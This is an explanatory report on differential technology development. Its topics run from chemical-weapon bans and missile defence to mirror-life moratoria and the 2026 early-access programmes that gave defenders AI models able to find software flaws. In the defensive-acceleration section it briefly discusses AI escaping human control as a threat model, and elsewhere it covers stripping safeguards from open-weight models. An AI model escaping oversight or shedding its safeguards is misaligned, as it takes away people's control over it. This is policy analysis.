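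However, the idea of banning gas predated the First World War. Several European governments had promised in 1899 not to use gas shells, but that promise did not prevent gas attacks in 1915. By 1918 soldiers had masks and gas had failed to decide the war, so armies gave up less by renouncing it than they would have by renouncing a decisive weapon. Each side in the Second World War also expected the other to retaliate if it used gas. The Geneva Protocol offered less protection to victims who could not retaliate in kind, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having signed it.

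Gas was already in large-scale use by the end of the First World War, in which armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did not stop anyone from making more. A treaty against producing and stockpiling chemical weapons took effect only in 1997, after Iraq had used them against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens.

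## Whether the order can be predicted and changed

To change the order in which technologies are developed, people have to recognise years ahead which ones will protect them and which will endanger them, and then speed up or slow down the right ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, identify these two requirements and conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

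### Technologies that are hard to sort

Michael Nielsen is less confident in people's foresight. Bostrom's principle is often shortened to working on defensive technologies before offensive ones, and Nielsen gives five examples that are hard to classify as either.

Many analysts warned that a country with a shield against long-range missiles, like the one President Reagan proposed in the 1980s, might be readier to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation, or that its rival might do something rash in response. Although such a shield seems purely defensive, it would raise the expected number of deaths if it halved the deaths in a nuclear war but more than doubled the chance of one.

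The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is also ambiguous, because it lets one country devastate another but is meant to dissuade anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks its effect may depend on the country's institutions, its relations with others and how easily it could use the same forces to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who keeps them from the victims, as in Curran and Eyal's example of a secretly vaccinated population. Nielsen still regards vaccines as protective on the whole.

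Nielsen's other examples are brain–computer interfaces and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. A direct link between brains and computers might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help companies and governments dominate individuals. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, but in 2019 Bostrom advised against developing any form that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. People have often told Nielsen that such cases aren't ambiguous, but some say brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive and others say they are obviously offensive.

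More engineering knowledge would not settle all of these disagreements. Two analysts could agree on how many missiles a shield would stop and still disagree about whether it was protective if only one of them expected the Soviet Union to panic.

Nielsen therefore wonders whether the category is well enough defined to be useful. He finds existing technologies fairly easy to judge, and counts flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft as clear successes. But people mostly use the idea to choose among new technologies by their long-run effects, which are much harder to foresee. He reaches no firm conclusion, but recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds regularly judge each line of work.

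Funders now spend money based on these judgements, so mistakes matter. If a protective project lowers some risk by one unit and a misjudged project raises it by three, a funder does good on balance only if it is right about more than three-quarters of its projects. If its mistakes only waste money, it can be wrong most of the time and still do some good. An unsure funder should therefore prefer projects that would be harmless if misjudged, such as better masks.

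### When the sorting is easier

Sandbrink and colleagues start from a specific risk and classify technologies by how they affect it, rather than trying to sort all technology into defence and offence. This gives four kinds. Anders Sandberg, one of the five authors, discusses them in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, from which these examples come.

| Kind of technology | Effect on the risk | Example |
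| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Raises it | Experiments that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Lowers it by modifying the risky technology | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers it without modifying the risky technology | Encryption that a quantum computer could not break |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Animal vaccines that cannot spread by themselves, in place of contagious ones |

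Starting from a specific risk removes some of the ambiguity. A missile shield could reduce the risk from a single accidental launch and increase the risk of a deliberate war. An analyst can say both without contradiction, but someone still has to weigh one risk against the other. Sandbrink and colleagues accept this and present the approach as a way to generate policy options that then need broader assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), no longer uses Bostrom's term.

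Some predictions about military technology have been badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, so he published it, and American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

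Sandberg thinks prediction is easier in three situations. The first is when the danger follows from what defines the technology, as with the atomic bomb, since physicists knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones. The second is when the technology improves in small steps, so people can extrapolate from earlier versions. The third is when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe the harm and respond, as they did with cars. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to predict. This fits the history of electricity, whose military uses even Fiske misjudged.

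A protective technology is also more likely to work if it acts directly on the problem, if people can measure its success by criteria they agree on, and if it improves on something that already exists. Sandberg takes these conditions from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson's work on technological fixes. A vaccine against a known virus can meet all three. A missile shield acts less directly, because its effect on the risk of war depends on how a rival government reacts.

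Waiting would make prediction easier but the technology harder to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Winickoff describes in an OECD publication. While a technology is new, changing its course may be easy and cheap, but people may not yet see why they should. Late action can still be worthwhile, as Sandbrink and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper. For example, cars had been common for decades before most had seat belts.

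### Whether everything gets built anyway

Even perfect foresight would be useless if nobody could affect what gets built. One reason to doubt that anyone can is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg gives the example of the helicopter, which Leonardo da Vinci imagined centuries before anyone flew one. He adds that the need or desire for a capability might come from only one person or a small group. Since technical goals usually become easier to achieve over time, some people will eventually be able to build very dangerous things.

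But the conjecture gives no dates, so it is consistent with Bostrom's view that people can still affect timing and order. Delays can be very long even when nobody intends them. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Workshops of his time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

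The conjecture's lack of dates also strengthens the case for imperfect bans, which Nielsen compared to house locks. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a dangerous device is 10 percent each year, and a leaky ban reduces it to 2 percent. Somebody will eventually build the device in either case, as the conjecture predicts, but the ban raises the average wait from 10 years to 50, and the chance that the device still does not exist after 20 years from 12 percent to 67 percent.

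Sandberg reviewed many attempts to restrain technologies and found none that was completely effective. They tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but hardly anyone wanted it. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, though some countries have since developed lasers that only dazzle. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code and send it over the internet.

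Bans also affect research and open business more than they affect crime, because researchers need funding and companies fear lawsuits. Prohibiting recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific study of them, while criminals kept producing them and invented new ones. Banning a whole dual-use technology could similarly delay its medical uses by decades while hardly delaying its harmful ones, the reverse of what differential technological development is meant to achieve.

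### Paying for protection

Slowing a technology usually requires almost everyone to cooperate, but a single willing funder may be enough to speed it up. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If they judge independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one releases it. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective projects. If five funders judge a good proposal independently and each has a 60 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one pays for it.

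Solar power is Sandberg's main example of deliberate acceleration. Its supporters explicitly wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they feared these would run out. Early panels were too expensive to compete, but their price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11 percent of its original price. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them bad models because their funding came from rivalry between superpowers.

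Funding helps most with neglected subjects, where researchers learn the most from the first studies, and with simple technologies that engineers already partly understand. It helps less if a protective technology needs entirely new tools, and little if nobody uses the result.

Encryption may be the best example of a defence begun before the weapon exists. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Nobody has one yet, but Google, the US National Security Agency and others are already working on replacements for this encryption. They need to finish well before the computer arrives, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the computer works.

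### Restricting the riskiest uses

A government could also allow a technology in general but restrict particular uses. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) analyses when this makes sense. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one has seriously harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer people go without seeing a disaster, the less likely they think one is.

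A planner who cares about everyone should adopt the new technology in a given sector only if

*G* > *μλη* × *H*,

where *G* is the extra output each year, *μ* is the current probability that the hidden danger is real, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not then switch back. *H* is the total loss from being stuck, including the old technology's lost output, with future losses discounted.

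Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year in some sector and improves by 1 percent a year, while the new one produces 150. The planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year. There is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, a 10 percent yearly chance that a real danger would appear, and a 50 percent chance that the planner would then be stuck with it. The yearly risk of being stuck with a disaster is therefore 1 percent. The most harm the planner should be willing to risk in that sector depends on how fast the new technology improves.

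| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Largest acceptable harm in the first year of a disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 225 |
| 3% | 200 |
| 4% | 175 |

The most surprising result of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that a technology that improves faster deserves more caution. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the harm grows along with the benefits. When benefits grow quickly, a short delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the gains lie in the future.

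The planner becomes less strict over time. After about eight years without a disaster, the chance that the danger is real falls from 20 to 10 percent. With 2 percent improvement, and output held at its original level for simplicity, the acceptable harm rises from 225 to 375. The planner therefore begins with the safest sectors and adds riskier ones later.

Firms would move too fast because they bear only part of the harm. By the same rule, a firm that bore a tenth of the harm would accept harms of up to 2,250. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax that varies by sector could fully correct this. If such a tax is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm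 until the risk of disaster is low enough.

In theory, that policy would put beneficial uses before weapons, but the model has one planner and no foreign rival. In practice, the government that would have to forbid the weapon is often its main customer, and in the Anthropic dispute the US government punished a company for setting its own limits on use. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. If a danger appears only when the technology is used, a cautious start produces less evidence about it, and a decade without visible harm is less reassuring.

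Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares restrictions imposed in advance with penalties imposed after harm occurs. In his model of two competing lines of research, penalties often work better, especially liability for the damage. Penalties probably suit many risky products, but they are less useful for catastrophes, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 percent of it, and a government that uses a weapon may pay nothing.

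### Tools that can make only some things

Builders could also put the restriction into the technology. Drexler's 1986 plan relied on assemblers that could make only certain products, and in Open Philanthropy's notes on his 2015 interview, he still considers this the most effective way to keep desktop factories from making weapons. The first factories would make a narrow range of products, which their makers could carefully widen. An owner would find it very hard to convert a well-designed factory by hand, because the conversion would take tools as capable as the unrestricted factory the owner wanted.

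These factories would separate medical uses from weapons uses, which a uranium enrichment plant cannot do. But they restrict only the people who buy them. Drexler thought governments could probably control access to factories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but he knew of no effective policy to stop others from developing their own. He said that ensuring people build only safe factories was mainly an institutional problem.

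The same idea already exists in biology, where companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. Sandberg wants research on better checks, because comparing orders with a list of known pathogens may miss new ones. Benchtop machines that make DNA will need their own safeguards, since their owners do not have to order DNA from a company.

Such safeguards are much easier to include from the start than to add later. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code. Officers resented the locks, and the armed forces took many years to put them into use. According to one account, the armed forces may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

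### Choosing who develops the technology

Chris Phoenix wanted an open community of hobbyists and academics, rather than a secret government project, to develop atomically precise manufacturing. In GiveWell's notes, he suggests that a private funder first ask a group of experts to check his reasoning. They would judge whether a secret project would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology is too dangerous even for an open community to develop.

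If the experts favoured the open route, the funder could hire a few scientists to design cheap packages of tools and projects for hobby groups. Phoenix modelled this idea on RepRap, a project Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could make its own plastic parts. A modest sum might have had a large effect, since Phoenix estimated that the whole field received only about $1 million a year, excluding any secret programme.

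If hobbyists succeeded in the open, they could set off the secret project that Phoenix feared. He expected that once people agreed the technology was feasible, many more would start work on it, and that a group with a credible public plan could speed up the field substantially. Governments would read the same plan and could then copy the hobbyists' results, adding the money and coordination that the hobbyists lacked.

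A government can also use its influence over a supplier that nobody can replace. Nielsen's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2024. People in the industry told him that the machines are surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it. Several confidently explained how the monopoly arose, but each gave a different reason. If nobody understands how such a bottleneck forms, governments probably cannot create one for the next dangerous technology.

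Secrecy can have a similar effect. Under a 1952 law, the US government can order inventors to keep patents secret if publication would harm national security. It has done so for laser enrichment of uranium, which Bostrom gave as an example of a technology worth holding back. Sandberg judges that the orders have kept inventions out of public view and reduced later work based on them, even after the government lifted the orders. The government can still use the inventions itself, so the orders delay the spread of a weapon more than its first appearance.

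### Stopping before anyone starts: mirror life

Biologists are trying to stop research toward mirror bacteria about a decade or more before anyone could create one. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and key parts of the human immune system might not detect it. If it escaped, it might spread widely and infect people, animals and plants.

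Some of the scientists who warn against creating mirror organisms once worked towards making them. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for research on making mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In December 2024 recipients of that grant joined more than 30 scientists who warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Two of the signatories, Adamala and Glass, write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who do not call for bans lightly.

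The danger is uncertain. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and the scientists' 300-page technical report uses "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have also noted that its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells as well as harder for the immune system to detect.

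By October 2026 the effort had won broad support but still relied mostly on voluntary restraint. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American philanthropies, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund such work. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore in September to discuss the subject. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms, and that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban at their September meeting. It describes a US-China agreement as only a possibility.

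The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards them. These accounts could both be true if that work has stopped, or if researchers are making the parts for other reasons.

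Those other reasons make it hard to decide where to stop. Mirror molecules could be valuable medicines because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Making them does not require a living mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* therefore recommends limiting work aimed at mirror life and screening DNA orders, while still allowing useful molecules. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It could make such medicines easier to produce, but it would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

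The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which could make stronger government action easier later. Regulating the key enabling technologies would need more discussion. This order makes sense if the scientists were right in 2024 that mirror life was at least ten years away, but an unexpected laboratory advance could come before the stronger measures are in place.

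Mirror life is close to the easiest kind of research to stop. It needs large investments and several scientific advances, few people want it, and its main benefits are available without it. A weapon that a frightened government wanted would be much harder to stop, as the Soviet biological programme showed. Stopping mirror life research also gives biologists time they could use to develop ways of detecting and treating mirror infections, in case somebody eventually ignores the ban. Without that work, a ban that failed after 30 years would leave people as unprotected as they are now.

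### The dispute over defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defence, from cleaner indoor air to more secure software. He was optimistic about technology in general, and worried that attempts to control AI centrally could give too much power to whoever controlled it. Good defences would let people stay safe without trusting a powerful authority to decide who is dangerous. The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* places his idea in the same tradition as Bostrom's, though Buterin puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on slowing down dangerous ones.

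Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about this approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI under present conditions. They expect companies to release highly capable AI models openly, which would help malicious people make biological weapons, and they think such weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. They also expect superintelligent AI to escape human control by default, which air filters and vaccines would do little to prevent.

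They would prefer governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. The halt might last for decades. They concede that it would be hard to carry out, would slow the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also depend heavily on keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced computer chips, protect the files that contain the most capable AI models and encourage companies to block malicious use. Against rival states they rely on deterrence. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because it works only while governments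 can see and disrupt one another's projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat some defences as dangerous. Their list of "superweapons" that AI might produce includes a missile defence that removes an enemy's ability to retaliate. This is Nielsen's hard case again, and it is a problem for defensive acceleration, which needs a way to tell defences that make everyone safer from those that frighten a rival into attacking. Buterin's examples mostly avoid the problem, because clean air in one country does not threaten another.

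How well defence can keep up depends on the field. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, defenders had the advantage in the long run for software flaws but not for missile defence. AI companies have also begun to give defenders early access to their AI models for work on software flaws. Defence may be harder in biology because a new virus can spread while researchers are still testing a vaccine, although masks and clean air can protect people before one is ready.

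Suppose, for illustration, that cyberattacks and engineered pandemics each carry a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, and that investment in defence removes nine-tenths of the cyber risk but none of the biological risk. The total falls from about 2 percent to 1.1 percent, and even perfect software would lower it by only another 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that a halt on AI would remove nine-tenths of both risks if governments agreed to it. Pursuing a halt would then reduce the expected risk more than investing in defence only if the chance of agreement were above 50 percent. Barnett and Scher would reply that this leaves out the danger they fear most, which is AI escaping human control. If that added another 2 percent a year, and only a halt could reduce it, again by nine-tenths, the necessary chance of agreement would fall to about 25 percent. Governments could also do both, since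 an agreement to halt AI would still allow investment in defences such as air filters.

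## Giving defenders early access to AI models that find software flaws

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began a large practical test of putting defence first. Their newest AI models can find security flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Such a model could help a software company repair its products or help a criminal attack them. The two companies have therefore given selected defenders early access, so that these defenders can repair the worst flaws before attackers have comparable models.

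Companies that give defenders early access can delay the weapon's spread but not its creation. The weapon already works when the defenders start, because a model that can find a flaw can often write the exploit too. The companies' plan therefore aims only at Bostrom's more lenient condition from 2002, that defences be ready before the weapon spreads.

A head start matters even if both sides eventually search equally hard. If each finds 50 of a program's 100 flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, both will find about 25 of the same ones. A defender that starts early can repair those before the attacker begins. If they start together, the attacker may be able to use some of those flaws for months.

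### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was good at finding flaws because it was good at writing and reasoning about code. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in a widely used video program for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

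Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to defend their own systems and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The company did not plan to release the model to the public.

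The programme fits the selfish argument for putting beneficial uses first. Anthropic's partners had a lot of software to protect and were also potential customers, so Anthropic could make money by helping them defend it while also serving the public.

Both companies then widened access in steps.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities |
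| April | Gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Extends its programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| May | Adds IBM | Launches Daybreak, a programme for security professionals |
| June | Adds about 150 organisations; releases a public model that blocks risky security work | |
| August | Puts Mythos 5 inside security products | Splits Daybreak into two levels of access |
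| October | Opens Mythos models to verified applicants at three levels | |

The organisations that joined in June included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

In August Anthropic tried a different kind of restriction. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can give the model their own instructions, and much lower when they receive only a finished product such as a suggested fix. Customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan code they own but cannot ask it for an exploit. This is close to Drexler's idea of a factory that can make only certain products, and it has the same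 limit, since it restricts the customers but not the company that runs the model.

The October programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, lets individuals use Mythos models for defensive work after an identity check. Only organisations can get the two higher levels. The middle level covers authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems and allows up to 75 approved users. The top level covers similar tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payments and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for the top level. The original Glasswing members move to that level.

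### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI wanted to give a much larger group of defenders access from the start. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to set objective criteria, verify identities and automate as much of the process as possible. Even so, it first gave its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

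Daybreak has had a similar division since August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the lower level, Blue, removes the filters that block many security questions, while the upper level, Red, adds models trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out 1.5 percent of the time, the same model with Blue access 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access 95 percent. So Blue users get more help than the public with everyday defence, but hardly any more with the most dangerous tasks.

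By October the two companies' programmes looked much more alike than they had in April, but OpenAI lets approved individuals into its upper level and Anthropic does not.

An identity check can't predict what applicants will do later. If one approved user in a thousand were malicious, a programme with 5,000 users would give a powerful model to five attackers. Thieves could also take over an honest user's account, which is one reason OpenAI began in September to require hardware security keys for individual Daybreak users. A smaller programme reduces these risks but leaves more defenders without access.

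### Measuring the effect on software

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws to measure what Glasswing changed. When a company discloses a flaw, usually with a repair, the flaw normally receives a standard number and a date. Many records also name the person who found it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, about six months on each side of the launch. The 13 were Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM.

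Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join. Mosk credits Glasswing with any growth in disclosures at the Glasswing firms beyond the growth at the Chinese firms. If disclosures had risen by 10 percent at the Chinese firms and 142 percent at the Glasswing firms, for example, he would put the effect at 120 percent, because 2.42 divided by 1.10 is 2.2.

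His actual estimate is also about 120 percent. A Glasswing firm had disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose even faster, to about two and a half times the earlier level. The model also helped find flaws that can be detected only by understanding how the program is supposed to behave. Disclosures of these rose about as much as disclosures of errors that make a program crash, which AI detects most easily.

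The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Mosk also tested a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect. Adding Russian firms to the comparison did not change the result, but they contributed only ten flaws, so the result is mainly about China.

The increase is much smaller, about 40 percent, and less certain when Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. This comparison ends in May, before the programme expanded, and the difference from the Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months. Some of the 26 may have had early access themselves, since Anthropic did not name every organisation in the programme, and this would hide part of the effect. But the 26 firms could also use good public models that were unavailable to Chinese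 firms, so the lower figure may better reflect what early access adds for a company that already has other AI tools.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the firms' own use of Mythos. Flaws credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, but that was only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with any flaw in 2024. Some of these may come from Anthropic and its partners examining each other's software, which the records count as outside reports. Others may come from newcomers using public AI tools.

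### Repairs and outside researchers

Finding more flaws would not help much if companies could not repair them, but Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. He could rule out an increase of more than about 13 percent in repair times for flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for the flaws they find. Groups that distribute versions of Linux, a free operating system, still passed on repairs in a median of one day.

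Those figures cover only flaws that companies have repaired and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Anthropic's partners and the 13 firms are not exactly the same organisations, but many discovered flaws were probably still waiting to be checked and repaired.

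Glasswing also affected independent researchers, who search other companies' software and are often paid for each flaw they report. They had no access to Mythos and were competing with companies that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had reported flaws in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China. Researchers were no more likely to stop working.

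If access caused this move, it spread some of the benefit to companies outside the programme. But most researchers report few flaws, so even a large percentage change involves little work. For those who had concentrated on Glasswing software, the drop was about one reported flaw every two years. Their reports on that software had also been drifting down before the launch.

### Attacks on the repaired software

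Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. However, the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used did not change detectably relative to the large firms outside China.

Most of the fall could come from companies disclosing more flaws. Suppose they disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If companies then disclose 2,200 and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.6 percent even though no attacks were prevented. That drop would explain about 0.8 of the 0.9 percentage points.

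A fall in the number of flaws that attackers are already using when the company discloses them would be better evidence of success. Mosk found no such fall, but it might not be visible yet, because the Glasswing firms have only about four such cases a month and attackers probably prepared many of the recent ones before April. His data rule out a doubling of attacks on the firms' products but not a moderate rise or fall, and he calls the drop in the share suggestive.

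The result is still mildly encouraging. Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so doubling disclosures could have caused a wave of attacks. Mosk found no evidence of one in the first few months, though public exploit code increased by about two thirds compared with the large firms outside China. He could not see whether users installed the repairs. A hospital that updates its computers once a year might be in more danger than before, because attackers can now read about more of the flaws it still has.

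Anthropic also chose the participants, which are among the world's largest technology companies. Their experience is weak evidence about whether a small company with two programmers could handle twice as many flaws.

### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag between open-weight and leading closed models. The institute tested AI models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It performed about as well as a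 leading closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks.

That puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for models released between January and September 2025. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026, so defenders who joined later would have had much less time to prepare.

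| Who got a Mythos model | When | Head start with a lag of four to seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch partners | 7 April | Four to seven months |
| Organisations added in the expansion | 2 June | About two to five months |
| Verified individuals | From 6 October | At most about a month |

Disclosing 10,000 flaws might take 21 months, much longer than even the launch partners' head start would last. The partners could use that head start better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

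The lag for Mythos Preview itself may be longer. The institute warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and soon made it available to download. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, so the head start on this kind of task may have been little more than three months.

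Kimi K3 did far worse at writing exploits. The Decoder reports that in tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a complete exploit, while the leading American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set of challenges. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to attacks, so completing one does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

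Other developers can also end defenders' head start by building similar models. Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. Since OpenAI also restricts the most dangerous uses, this did not immediately give attackers the same ability. But each time another company builds such a model, one more company has to keep its model secure and its safeguards working.

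Attackers may not need a model as good as Mythos. A cheaper one can search the same program many times. SC Media quotes a security executive whose tests showed that good supporting software mattered more than the choice of model. In the British institute's tests, an attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Whether the companies really put defence first

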